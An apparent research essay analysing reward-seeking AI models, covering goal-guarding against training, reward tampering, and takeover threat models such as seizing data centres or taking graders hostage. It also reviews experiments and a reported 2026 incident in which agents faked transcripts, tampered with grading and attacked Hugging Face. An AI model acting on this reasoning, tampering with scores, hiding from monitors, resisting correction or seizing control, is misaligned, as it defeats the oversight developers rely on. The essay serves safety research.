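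The earlier policy-gradient formula gives a push towards confessing of 0.1 for a model that confesses half the time, but only 0.0004 for one that confesses once in a thousand attempts. Training can therefore correct a model that lies half the time much faster than one that almost always lies.

In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to grade both a model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and it learned to fool the judge by putting the required number in brackets after a sentence of a different length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting violations in the answers, yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. This supports the claim that honest confession can be the easiest way to earn reward. It doesn't show that training narrowed the model's concern to the current task, because a model that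 had never thought about later tasks would have learned the same behavior.

Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, in which a model had a reason to fail because a score above 50% would prevent its release. Most of the apparent errors were borderline cases in which the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the limit. A desire to be released is the kind of motive a confession would need to reveal here, but a few borderline cases on one test are weak evidence.

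Other kinds of training could create similar conflicts. Several copies of a model might work on one large program, with each copy scored on its own part to give clearer feedback about particular actions. A copy that stops to fix another's bug then does worse on its own part. A beyond-episode seeker might also try to change the grader, influence which tasks come next or leave clues for later copies. Monitors would penalize some of these attempts, and the rest would still take effort away from the current task.

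Shared work could also widen a model's concern for reward. *The Pando Problem*, a discussion of AI individuality, suggests that copies trained on parts of a larger task may develop habits that fit being part of a larger agent. They might then keep cooperating even after developers set them to check one another. If all the copies share one reward, their project is a single episode, and training rewards helping. The habit becomes a concern for reward beyond the episode only if it carries over to tasks with separate scores. Whether shared work narrows or widens a model's concern may therefore depend on how companies divide the reward.

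Krueger and colleagues used a method they call context swapping to try to undo the cooperation that population-based training had produced in their agents. They trained several agents in parallel and moved each one to a different copy of the environment after every step. An agent that cooperated then helped whichever agent came next, so it gained no advantage over the others. Cooperation fell almost to the level seen without population-based training, although it still reached 20% in some runs with small populations.

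In a larger simulation of a news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and context swapping did not prevent this. Context swapping would also be a poor fit for a language model whose copies all share the same weights. It would remove an advantage from any one copy, but a model that already valued every copy's reward would be just as willing to help the next one.

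### A narrower goal or a hidden one

Training that often punishes a model for acting on its concern for later reward may weaken that concern or teach the model to act on it more carefully. To protect the concern, the model has to understand the pressures on it, plan around them and carry out the plan consistently. Training may remove the concern before the model can do all this.

Narrowing a model's concern from reward in future episodes to reward in the current one may only require changing what the model counts as itself. That is a smaller change than turning a family man into someone devoted to the distant future. Some models also wouldn't resist this narrowing. A model that cares only about reward over the next hour, however many episodes that covers, has no reason to protect its goal from changes that training will make over the next week.

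However, a reward-seeker already pays attention to how its overseers judge it, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. A concern for later reward that develops before the model learns to guard it also has an advantage over goals that might develop later. Once the model reliably does what training rewards in order to protect that concern, it scores well, so training puts little pressure on the concern to change.

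*The goal-guarding hypothesis*, a section of Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, calls it "at least non-obvious" that playing along with training would protect a model's goals. The strongest version of the idea is that goals stop changing once a model aims for high reward, because training can then improve only its ability. Carlsmith tests this with a thought experiment in which a trillionaire offers an altruist with no interest in bricks billions of dollars to give away if he first stacks bricks in the desert for a million years. Throughout, a machine adjusts the man's brain to strengthen whatever made him stack well. Carlsmith suspects that he would come to love well-stacked bricks. If a mind's goals and skills aren't separate, the machine can't improve the skills without changing the goals.

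He adds a worry that he first heard from the researcher Katja Grace. Suppose a model behaves well because it wants to make paperclips later. A model that wanted to make staples would behave equally well, so nothing in training keeps the goal fixed on paperclips, and it may change. Similarly, if a model that seeks reward in later episodes performs perfectly in training, there is no pressure on it either to limit its concern to the current episode or to keep caring about later ones. Small random changes in what it counts as itself could then make it seek reward only in the current episode, without affecting its score.

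A model could try to keep training from changing its goal by arranging its own thinking so that it would perform badly if the goal changed. Carlsmith thinks this would be very hard for any model that isn't wildly superhuman, partly because training might remove the arrangement.

Experiments could test whether training usually changes the goal or the strategy. Researchers could build a model organism that helps its other copies even when this lowers its own score, then train it on tasks where helping reduces its reward. Once the model stopped helping, they could freeze the weights, convince it that no further training would follow, and see whether it started helping again. If it did, the training had probably taught the model when to help without removing its concern for the other copies.

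### What the model would lose

Guarding a goal is worthwhile only if losing it would be costly. In the ten-episode example, a beyond-episode seeker that plays along in the first episode gives up 1.6 points in total. Suppose that $N$ further episodes follow in which it will be free to act on its goal. If training has narrowed the goal by then, the original model loses only what its copies would have gained by helping one another, which we can write as $d$ points per episode. If $p$ is the amount by which playing along raises the chance that the goal survives, guarding pays when

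$$p \times N \times d > 1.6$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $N = 100$, guarding is worth 2.5 points if $d$ is 0.05, so the model does better to guard its goal. If $d$ is 0.01, guarding is worth only 0.5 points, and the model does better to act on its goal now and let training change that goal.

| Reward lost per later episode if the goal narrows | Later episodes needed for guarding to pay, with $p = 0.5$ |
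|---|---|
| 0.01, because copies can rarely help one another | More than 320 |
| 0.05 | More than 64 |
| 0.2, as in the ten-episode example | More than 16 |
| 0.7, because the model does not count the changed model's reward as its own | At least 5 |

The last row could apply to a model that identifies with its present character. A model that identifies with its whole family of models loses much less when it is changed, so the broad identification that makes it care about other copies can also weaken its reason to resist a change. *The Artificial Self* suggests that a model that identifies with a character might also try to get its own conversations into the next generation's training data, so that the character continues in new weights.

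The value $p$ is how much playing along with training raises the probability that the goal survives. If that probability is 40% when the model acts on the goal openly and 90% when it plays along, $p$ is 0.5. It is small if episodes are isolated, because the goal is then likely to survive either way. It is also small if training changes goals whatever the model does, as Carlsmith's brick-stacker example suggests. Playing along makes most sense when training punishes open concern for later reward but leaves hidden concern mostly intact.

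The model may also have to give up reward many times. If it lost 1.6 points on each of 1,000 choices during training, then with $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.05$ it would need more than 64,000 later episodes to make up the 1,600 points. A widely used model could have that many conversations after its release, but someone would have to score them. If the model cares only about the score used in training, it can collect no more reward once training has stopped, and guarding its goal would have gained it nothing. Guarding the goal makes more sense for a model that also counts the verdicts of tests and monitors as reward, or that expects the company to keep training it on its work.

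### The price of looking ahead

Even a beyond-episode seeker that behaves perfectly has to do extra reasoning about later episodes. Carlsmith makes the same point about schemers. He guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs one possible advantage of schemers, that training could give them a simpler goal than a well-behaved model needs. Developers could increase the disadvantage by making models work under time pressure. But he allows that it might be too small to matter compared with everything else that influences training.

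*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* makes a forecast that favours this second possibility. In its proposed experiment, a model starts its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, then undergoes about as much reinforcement learning as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with a mild penalty for length. It gives a 75% chance that this training would not remove the scheming, because the training would try too few alternatives and leave too much room for unnecessary reasoning.

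Wasted thought may matter less than interaction between episodes. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that thinking about later reward lengthens an answer enough to lower its score by 0.002 points. For a model that does this half the time, the training pressure against the habit is 0.0005. The pressure against lying in the confession example was 0.1, or 200 times as strong, so confessions would exert more total pressure even if only one episode in 100 included one.

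A beyond-episode seeker can lose more reward through outright mistakes. It may wrongly conclude that training is over and start acting on its goal, or it may fail to hide that it is holding back. It may also avoid blatant cheating for fear of detection, and so earn less than an on-episode seeker that cheats and gets full marks. Unlike a paperclip-seeker, it is also tempted by easily available reward.

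Developers' tests, by contrast, favor goal-guarding beyond-episode seekers, because on-episode seekers are more likely to reveal themselves in honest tests. Suppose that a company's training method produces an on-episode seeker 70% of the time and a goal-guarding beyond-episode seeker 30% of the time. The company's tests catch half of the on-episode seekers and a tenth of the goal-guarders, and whenever a model fails, the company trains a new one. The model it finally releases then has about a 44% chance of being a goal-guarder. A second, equally effective round of independent tests would raise that chance to 58%.

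Redwood Research describes a similar effect, in which developers who repeatedly reject or retrain models for visible misbehaviour favour models with longer-term aims, because those models have a reason to behave well under inspection. The tests still help if developers use each failure to find out what went wrong with the training method. In the example, the share of goal-guarders rises only because the company keeps using the same method until a model passes.

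### Drift during use

Redwood Research warns that a model that cares only about the current episode when it is released could develop more ambitious motives while in use, even if its weights never change. Copies of a model increasingly share memory files, message channels and code. If one copy starts to pursue a long-term goal, it can write notes that lead others to adopt that goal. A copy that cares only about its current score has much less reason to spread its goal, so long-term goals may displace short-term ones even if they rarely arise.

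Such a goal could start in several ways. A company may give a copy an unusually ambitious task, or a copy may cover up a mistake and then have to hide the cover-up too. A copy could also notice that nobody is scoring it. A model that has always aimed at reward must then work out what it wants when there is no reward, and the result is hard to predict. Redwood gives an example of a trait that spread from text to text, the period when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, often called itself MechaHitler.

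A reward-seeker may shift especially easily from caring about reward in the current episode to caring about reward in later ones, for the same reason that training could easily reverse the shift. The Redwood post suggests that notes passed between copies might be enough to cause it. It also speculates that a model that reflects on its goals will find the boundary between episodes arbitrary and start to care about what happens after the current one. Carlsmith doubts this kind of argument. Some people have adopted very long-term goals after philosophical reflection, but many reflective people still choose short-term ones, and a model may not need to reflect in this way to do difficult work.

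How far a wider goal spreads depends on how many other copies each affected copy influences. Suppose that ten copies develop the goal independently and that each copy with the goal passes it on to $m$ others on average. If $m$ is below 1, the total is $10/(1-m)$, which is 20 copies if $m$ is 0.5 and 100 if $m$ is 0.9. If $m$ is above 1, the goal can keep spreading until no unaffected copies remain.

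Redwood Research's proposed precautions would mostly lower this number. Developers could limit channels that people can't read, audit models throughout their use, and use monitors that start afresh each time so they don't carry over a goal from earlier work. Redwood also proposes a new kind of safety test, in which a team playing the attacker controls only a small fraction of a model's actions and tries to cause a failure elsewhere. Continuing to train the model during use, on tasks that interact, could also shift its concern back towards reward in the current episode.

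### Estimates

For models released in the near future, the Redwood post tentatively gives a 55% chance to on-episode reward-seekers, 25% to beyond-episode seekers that guard their goals, and 20% to beyond-episode seekers that don't. These figures apply only if the model is one of these three kinds. If the chance of that were 30%, the chance of a goal-guarding beyond-episode seeker would be 7.5%, and the chance of any beyond-episode seeker would be 13.5%.

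The post favours the on-episode kind because it expects near-future models to be poor at guarding their goals, their sense of self to be easy to change, and at least some training episodes to interact. Some of these reasons may hold for longer than others. Models should get better at guarding their goals as they become more capable, and companies can decide how much their training episodes interact. If a model's sense of self is easy to change, training can more easily narrow its concern, but shared notes can also more easily widen it again.

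The nearest comparable figure is Carlsmith's 2023 estimate of about a 25% chance of scheming. Carlsmith assumes that the model was trained with standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks, and that it has coherent goals, understands its situation and is somewhat better than people at its work. The estimate includes schemers with any final goal but leaves out beyond-episode reward-seekers that don't seek power. He thinks that training on shorter tasks could reduce the risk and that more powerful models would increase it.

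*Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* is far more pessimistic, arguing that almost every reward function in the research literature would eventually produce an AI that pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to misbehave badly. The argument is mainly about future AI that works like a human brain, but it extends to language models if their abilities come to depend overwhelmingly on reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. If it is correct, then even if most near-future models are on-episode seekers, that would be temporary.

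## Whether such a model would tamper with or seize the reward process

A model that values reward can get more of it by doing better work or by interfering with the scoring. Some kinds of interference make sense only for a model that looks beyond the current episode. Suppose a model has to speed up a program, and an automatic test times the result. The model could write code that is fast only on the inputs the test uses. It could change the recorded time, or edit the timing program so that it reports shorter times on every later task. At the extreme, it could take over the computers that run the tests and lock the developers out.

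| Act | On-episode seeker | Beyond-episode seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit a flaw in the test | Has a reason if this scores better than honest work | Has the same reason, but may hold back if discovery would cost it later reward |
| Alter the current score | Has a reason if it can do so before the score is final | Has the same reason, but may hold back if discovery would cost it later reward |
| Alter how later episodes are scored | Has no reason, unless the same change raises its current score | Has a reason if the later gains outweigh the cost and risk |
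| Take lasting control of the whole process | Has a reason only if it needs control to secure its current score | Has a reason once it is likely enough to succeed |

If a model rewrites a shared timing program to improve its own result, it also improves every later result, so developers can't tell from the edit whether it wanted reward in the current episode or in future ones. They would learn more from a change that takes effect only on the next task, because a model that seeks reward only in the current episode would have no reason to make it.

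### Tracing the paths to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the term "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. A model could tamper with the reward function, for example by editing the program that times its code, or with the information the function receives, for example by slowing down the computer's clock. Writing code that is fast only on the test's inputs doesn't count, because it leaves the reward process as the developers built it.

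To work out when an agent has a reason to tamper, they draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it can affect. Their diagrams follow the steps of a single episode, but the same method works for two. A small diagram of this kind has three paths:

action → finished work → today's score

action → today's grader → today's score

action → tomorrow's grader → tomorrow's score

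A model can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from its action to a score it values. An on-episode seeker values only today's score, which tomorrow's grader can't affect, so it has no reason to change that grader. A beyond-episode seeker also values tomorrow's score, so it might have a reason. The diagram alone can't establish this, because the model must also be able to change the grader, and the change must raise its reward. For example, the model gains nothing by changing a grader that already gives full marks for everything.

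Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and the user corrects it when the agent visits. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An agent that simply maximises reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it gets 3 points at each step, instead of the 1 point it would get for delivering only the diamond under the correct reward function.

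One remedy is to make the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to one that gives higher rewards. But if the agent foresees that a new function would change its later actions, it has a reason to keep the current one. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. A version that ignores how a new function would change its later actions doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

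Carlsmith describes a model that, in 2024, still wants to score well by 2023 standards. This model resembles the agent that avoids the user. It gains nothing from a more generous grader, but it may try to stop developers from introducing a new grader that would train it to behave differently. Everitt and colleagues also count this as tampering.

Their analysis covers agents designed to maximise reward, so it doesn't settle whether training gives a language model that aim. Some of their conclusions also fail if the reward function affects the world in other ways. For instance, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

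### Verdict, stored number or weight update

A model could value the grader's verdict, the stored number or the weight update, and each would require a different kind of tampering. The diagram shows all three as a single score.

| What the model values | Tampering that would help | Tampering that would not |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's verdict | Deceiving or pressuring the grader | Editing the number afterwards |
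| The stored number | Editing the record and protecting it | Changing the grader's mind once the record is fixed |
| The weight update | Changing the number before training uses it, or changing the training code | Editing the record after the update |

Redwood Research thinks that companies may well keep training models after release on the models' everyday work, and that the models will probably maintain the training code. It might then be hard to stop a capable model from subtly tampering with its own updates to strengthen its current patterns of behaviour.

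Carlsmith points out that a model could care about the score for only one episode and still have an unlimited time horizon, if it wants nobody ever to edit that score. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone changes the stored number, it has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years unchanged and a 37% chance of lasting a hundred. The model therefore has a reason to guard the record for as long as the record exists, and may want lasting control of the computers that hold it.

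Such a model wouldn't fit neatly into either column of the first table. It doesn't care how later episodes are scored, so it wouldn't corrupt the grader for those episodes, but it could still want to take over to protect the record of its score. A model that values the score only at the moment when training uses it doesn't have this reason to take over, because later changes to the record don't affect what it wanted.

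### When control becomes the best strategy

Cotra argues that, under most readings of "reward", a sufficiently powerful model would eventually do better by seizing control of its reward. While people control the scores, the model can't expect full marks every time, because graders make mistakes and training can improve a model only if better work earns more than worse work. A model that controlled the scores could give itself full marks on everything.

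At first, such a model would have little chance of taking control. In Cotra's scenario, this changes after Alex is released. People can no longer keep up with the research that Alex's copies do, so they have to score it on rough signs, such as whether profits are rising. The research also makes the copies more numerous and more capable, so they become more likely to win a conflict over the scores, while people become less able to see one coming.

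If Alex values the number in the company's records, it could seize the data centre, edit the number and defend the building against anyone trying to change the number back. If it values the score that people enter, it could take those people hostage. If it values their belief that it is doing well, it could control everything they see of its work, or alter their beliefs with drugs or surgery. In Cotra's view, Alex would have learned what training taught it and would be acting on that in circumstances where people could no longer stop it.

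A model's horizon affects when it would try to seize control of its reward. Suppose a model gets 0.7 points per episode while people are in charge, 1 point per episode if it takes control, and nothing more if it tries and fails. Its chance of success is 80% now and will be 99% in ten episodes. If it counts reward over 15 episodes, trying now yields an expected 12 points and waiting yields 11.95. If it counts 100 episodes, trying now yields 80 points and waiting yields 96.1. A model with a long horizon would therefore wait until it was more likely to succeed, so developers would be less likely to see a failed attempt than with a model that has a short horizon.

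Punishing failed attempts could also encourage a model to wait until it is likely to succeed. Cotra expects a company that caught Alex trying to seize power to give the attempt a large negative reward and look for similar behaviour in Alex's past. That would discourage anything people might discover and punish later, but not a takeover that left nobody able to punish it.

The argument is much weaker for an on-episode seeker. It doesn't need permanent control if it can edit its own score, and otherwise it must get control before the score becomes final. Redwood Research notes that taking over in a few actions is hard, so the risk depends on how large the model thinks its episode is. A model told to advance the frontier of AI has more scope than one told to improve a single part of training on a small budget. Dividing work into small tasks would reduce the risk but make it harder for copies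 of the model to work together on legitimate projects.

### Taking by force what people would give freely

Cotra's argument relies on people giving the model less than the maximum reward. Redwood Research's argument about outcome enforcement applies even if people give the model all the reward it seeks, because the model may predict some risk that they will stop.

Suppose a model wants only full marks and people give it them, but each year there is a 1% chance that they retire it or permanently stop. Over 100 years, the model can expect full marks for about 63 years. A takeover with a 90% chance of success would raise that to 90. But over a single day, the chance of losing full marks is about 0.003%, so a takeover would be safer only if it were almost certain to succeed.

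Redwood gives some reasons why force might become easier. Earlier models may have produced work that looks good but hides what is going on inside the company. Because of this, a later model could steer the company without an open fight. Even a weaker model might start copies of itself that nobody monitors, perhaps only to explore its surroundings. It would then have something to hide, and the copies could reason at length about what to do next.

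Redwood doubts that reward on one episode would motivate a takeover of the world. It also questions why an unmonitored copy would help the model that started it, since the copy probably expects no training and therefore no reward. It adds that models powerful enough to take over may no longer be seeking reward. Reflection or competition between goals may have made them more ambitious, or people or AIs may have begun to shape models' thinking directly instead of selecting them by their behaviour. Either change would make reward a less likely motive for a takeover, but would not necessarily make a takeover less likely.

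### Honest reward, the risk of getting caught and other copies

Models that can earn reward honestly have less reason to tamper. Suppose honest work earns $v$ points, while altering today's score earns 1 point if nobody notices and nothing if someone does. If $p$ is the chance of getting caught, an on-episode seeker should alter the score when

$$1 - p > v$$

A beyond-episode seeker also risks its later reward, which we can call $R$, if developers retire models they catch. For this model, altering the score pays when

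$$(1-p)(1+R) > v + R$$

With nine later episodes worth 0.7 points each, $R$ is 6.3. The table shows the risk below which each model would alter today's score.

| | Task on which honest work earns 0.7 | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| On-episode seeker | 30% | 100% |
| Beyond-episode seeker | 4.1% | 13.7% |

A longer horizon therefore makes a model more careful about altering its current score, though it also gives the model a reason to alter later ones. Both longer-horizon models and those that seek reward only in the current episode behave worst on impossible tasks. If a model of the second kind has no honest way to score, it can be expected to try anything that might work.

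Taking control of a company's whole reward process would probably need many copies. Suppose 1,000 copies must each give up 0.1 points of reward in the current episode to take part, and each copy that joins raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Success would raise every copy's reward by 0.3 points in each later episode. An on-episode seeker would refuse to join. A copy that also counts its own later reward, but not that of other copies, gains an expected 0.0003 points per later episode by joining, so it would join only if it counted more than 333 later episodes. It would do better to let the others take over without its help. A copy that counts every copy's reward gains an expected 0.3 points per later episode, so it would join even if it counted only one.

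Redwood Research doubts that selfishness would hold back very capable models, which could probably find a way to pool their efforts. Companies might also remove this obstacle by accident. If they rewarded each action for its estimated contribution to the success of an entire deployment, the model might treat the deployment as one episode, and all its copies would then be working for the same reward.

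### Early experiments

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model that learned mild forms of cheating would go on to tamper with its reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Then they gave it a mock copy of its own training code, including the program that computed its reward.

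The model rewrote that program in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%, although it had never trained on this task. In seven of those attempts, it also changed the code's tests so they wouldn't reveal the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 attempts. When the researchers retrained the cheating model to behave well on the early tasks, it tampered less often but didn't stop entirely.

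*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid et al., 2024) followed this up with several OpenAI models. These models could learn to game such tasks without the series of training tasks, by making repeated attempts and reflecting on the results. GPT-4o-mini sometimes edited its own reward function after training on high-scoring attempts collected this way. Both studies used models that are now far behind the frontier. Neither shows how far ahead the models looked, because editing the reward program could raise both current and later scores.

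### The attack on Hugging Face

Much richer evidence came from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

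Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. As far as the investigators know, nobody had built the research model to misbehave.

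Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't do honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag, probably by reading their transcripts. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flag. Instead they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and OpenAI says this did not improve their scores.

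The agents tried to replace the programs under attack with easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and interfere with the grading. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, a replaced program or a false record would change the information the grader receives, while interference with the grading could change the reward function. The agents had some success with the records, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those Wijk and colleagues studied, contain commands or results that the agents had faked. All the examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and they saw no agent succeed in erasing something it had already done.

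The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
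| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the grader, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, though it also describes how agents reasoned about the grader. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that OpenAI's first account, from 21 July, described the agents as looking only for solutions.

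By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day. This went beyond exploiting a flaw in a test. However, the new settings could affect an agent's own score, later scores or both, and Wijk and colleagues' findings about motives extend only to 13 July, so they don't show which of these the agents wanted.

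### Did the agents care about later episodes?

Some agents gave up their own chances to help other agents by setting up scripts that would send information about the grader to the message board after their own runs ended. Others deliberately disabled the programs they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would load. Each agent had its own task and score, so the benefit to other agents fell outside its episode. An on-episode seeker with a real chance of passing wouldn't do this, but a model that valued every copy's reward might.

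But most of these volunteers had little to lose. Many thought seeing the flag had already disqualified them, and the agents recruiting them looked for others with little computing budget left. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes so that the others gain 3. It would volunteer if it valued their reward at even 0.7% of its own.

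Agents with more to lose were sometimes reluctant. Minutes before submitting its work, the agent that first proposed the reporting scripts removed its own. It had estimated that an ambitious version carried perhaps more than a 20% risk to its task and would help in fewer than 5% of cases.

The agents also worried less about people than models protecting their later reward should. They often reasoned about fooling the grader or getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. Yet people can retrain or retire a model, and OpenAI did lock away the research model after the incident. However, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search for such reasoning, and it may have missed some or played it down.

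The incident shows that models will tamper with records and attack outside systems to pass a test, and that copies will cooperate even when they have separate tasks. It is much weaker evidence that models care about reward in later episodes. None of the reasons the investigators counted involved later training or future models' scores. Agents may also have helped one another out of habit, or because they took messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI trains its models to work together on shared tasks, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training.

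The message boards first appeared during training, before the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI traces them to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. Episodes that should have been independent could then affect one another. A plain policy gradient would reinforce asking for help and reading other agents' notes, since both can raise an agent's own score, but it would reinforce answering another agent's request only if the two shared a reward. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose. Repeating the training without shared tasks would show whether agents still learned to answer.

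## Whether it could be detected, or satisfied at low cost

The motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face are still uncertain, even though the agents left thousands of messages. Developers can test a model's motives more directly by offering it what they suspect it wants. If it wants reward, they may also be able to keep it cooperative by giving it plenty.

### Honest tests

Carlsmith, in *Why focus on schemers in particular*, describes two kinds of honest test and credits the idea to the AI strategy writer Holden Karnofsky. In one, developers let a model control everything that determines its reward on the current episode, and see whether it gives itself the maximum reward. In the other, they show it credible evidence that dishonest or harmful behaviour will score well. The offer is real in both tests, so there is no deception for a capable model to detect. Such a model might see through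 a trap, in which developers deceive it, for example about whether now is a good time to escape.

Redwood Research describes a setup in which the model controls its own weights and training inside a sealed container. Because the developers are honest about the situation, the model will probably realise that misbehaving could stop them from releasing it. A model that seeks reward only within the current episode would lose nothing it values if it weren't released, but one that seeks reward beyond the episode could lose all its later reward.

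A model that gives itself full marks may think it has permission. A test that offers reward for a harmful action avoids this problem, because a well-behaved model should refuse anyway. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the model may be well behaved, may not believe the offer, or may be protecting later reward.

A schemer could want almost anything, so Carlsmith suggests giving it a secure computing cluster and watching what it does. But it may want something a cluster can't provide. If the model is a beyond-episode reward-seeker, developers know to offer it reward but still have to work out how much.

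### How much to offer

Suppose a model can do ordinary work during the test for a score of $r$, and then expects a total of $V$ from later episodes. Or it can reveal itself for a one-off payment of $P$, after which the developers retire it. If it thinks they will keep their word with probability $b$, revealing itself pays when

$$bP > r + V$$

The table shows the payment that the developers must exceed if ordinary work earns 0.7 points per episode.

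| Later episodes the model counts | If it fully trusts the offer | If it thinks the offer is 50% likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| None (on-episode seeker) | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 7 | 14 |
| 99 | 70 | 140 |
| 9,999 | 7,000 | 14,000 |

If the highest possible score is 1, an on-episode seeker accepts only if it is more than 70% sure that the offer is real. On an impossible task, where $r$ is zero, it should accept however unlikely it thinks that is, so impossible tasks are a good setting for honest tests. To give a beyond-episode seeker more than 7 points, developers could run eight more episodes on trivial tasks and award full marks for each.

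A smaller reward will satisfy the model if it doesn't expect to be in use for long. If it thinks there is a 10% chance after each episode that a newer model will replace it, its expected total is 0.7/0.1, or 7 points, however far ahead it looks. With a 1% chance, the total is 70. A model that counts its successors' reward as its own may need even less. If a successor would average 0.65 points in the nine later episodes, the model loses only 0.45 points by being retired, and a reward above 1.15 points is enough.

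Once a model is out of use, it has much less to protect. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests promising a retired schemer resources if it points out where its copies secretly sabotaged safety research. The same offer could work on a retired reward-seeker, but the developers would learn the truth only after relying on its work.

### Why a model might not believe the offer

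A model can't easily tell whether developers will stop a test as soon as it misbehaves and then train the misbehavior away, because developers control what it reads and can train false beliefs into it, as Højmark and colleagues did to measure reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) lists efforts to teach AIs invented facts as something that could damage human credibility. One of the better methods for detecting reward-seeking may therefore make honest tests less convincing to models.

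Developers can offer a model more to make up for its distrust, but a very large offer may be harder to believe. Suppose the model in the second row of the table assigns a 50% probability to a promise of 16 points being real and a 4% probability to a promise of 160 being real. The smaller offer has an expected value of 8 points and the larger 6.4, so the model would accept the smaller offer and refuse the larger.

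The *Taxonomy* is more hopeful about models that do AI research inside a company. Such a model needs accurate knowledge of the field to be useful, and it can use that knowledge to judge how hard evidence would be to fake. If faking the evidence would cost more than honouring the deal, the model has a good reason to believe the offer. It could also try to implant false beliefs in another copy of itself to see how well this works. Developers could fake the results too, but this would add to the cost of the deception.

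Even considering an offer can be risky for a model with something to hide. The *Taxonomy* proposes telling every model to bargain as if it were misaligned, so that developers learn nothing from the bargaining alone. A reader of *Making deals with early schemers* suggests letting the model think the offer over in a demonstrably private scratchpad.

### Selection for concealment

If a model accepts the offer in an honest test, its developers still need a model they can use, so they might retrain it until it refuses. Retraining could remove the model's desire for reward, but it could also teach the model to disbelieve such offers or to care about staying in use. Repeating the test wouldn't distinguish these outcomes, because the model would refuse in all of them.

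In the earlier example, rejecting models that failed two rounds of tests raised the share of goal-guarders from 30% to 58%. Retraining could do more damage than rejection, because it can turn a model that reveals itself into one that doesn't. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* raises a similar concern that, if a model pleases graders for the sake of some later goal, alignment training may change its beliefs about the graders but not its values.

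This can happen even if developers never train on the test itself, since they might run it throughout training and keep changing other incentives until the results look better. Redwood Research also thinks a model might refuse the reward the first time it sees a test. If seeking reward has kept the model from being changed so far, it may naturally avoid a reward that would get it removed.

Developers could avoid these mistakes without much difficulty if they could tolerate repeatedly finding misaligned models. But competition may force them to choose between releasing a model they know is misaligned, training against the warning signs, and falling behind. Redwood also recommends gathering other evidence, for example by keeping some high-quality grading out of training and using it only to check for cheating. This can reveal misalignment in a model that would refuse an honest test, but it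 doesn't show whether the model cheats for current reward, for later reward or for something else.

### Giving the model what it wants

Redwood Research's proposal to satisfy models' easily met preferences compares them to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to give people honest ways to get food. Developers could similarly give a model high reward after every task unless they catch it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work.

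To find out how much reward would satisfy the model, developers would repeatedly offer it a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble on the best inexpensive reward they can provide, raising the guaranteed reward until the model preferred it. If the model only wants a high score from a grader, giving it one costs almost nothing. If it wants the score to change some weights, developers can calculate the update and never deploy the changed copy. Doing this for every output would raise the cost of running the model by about 70%.

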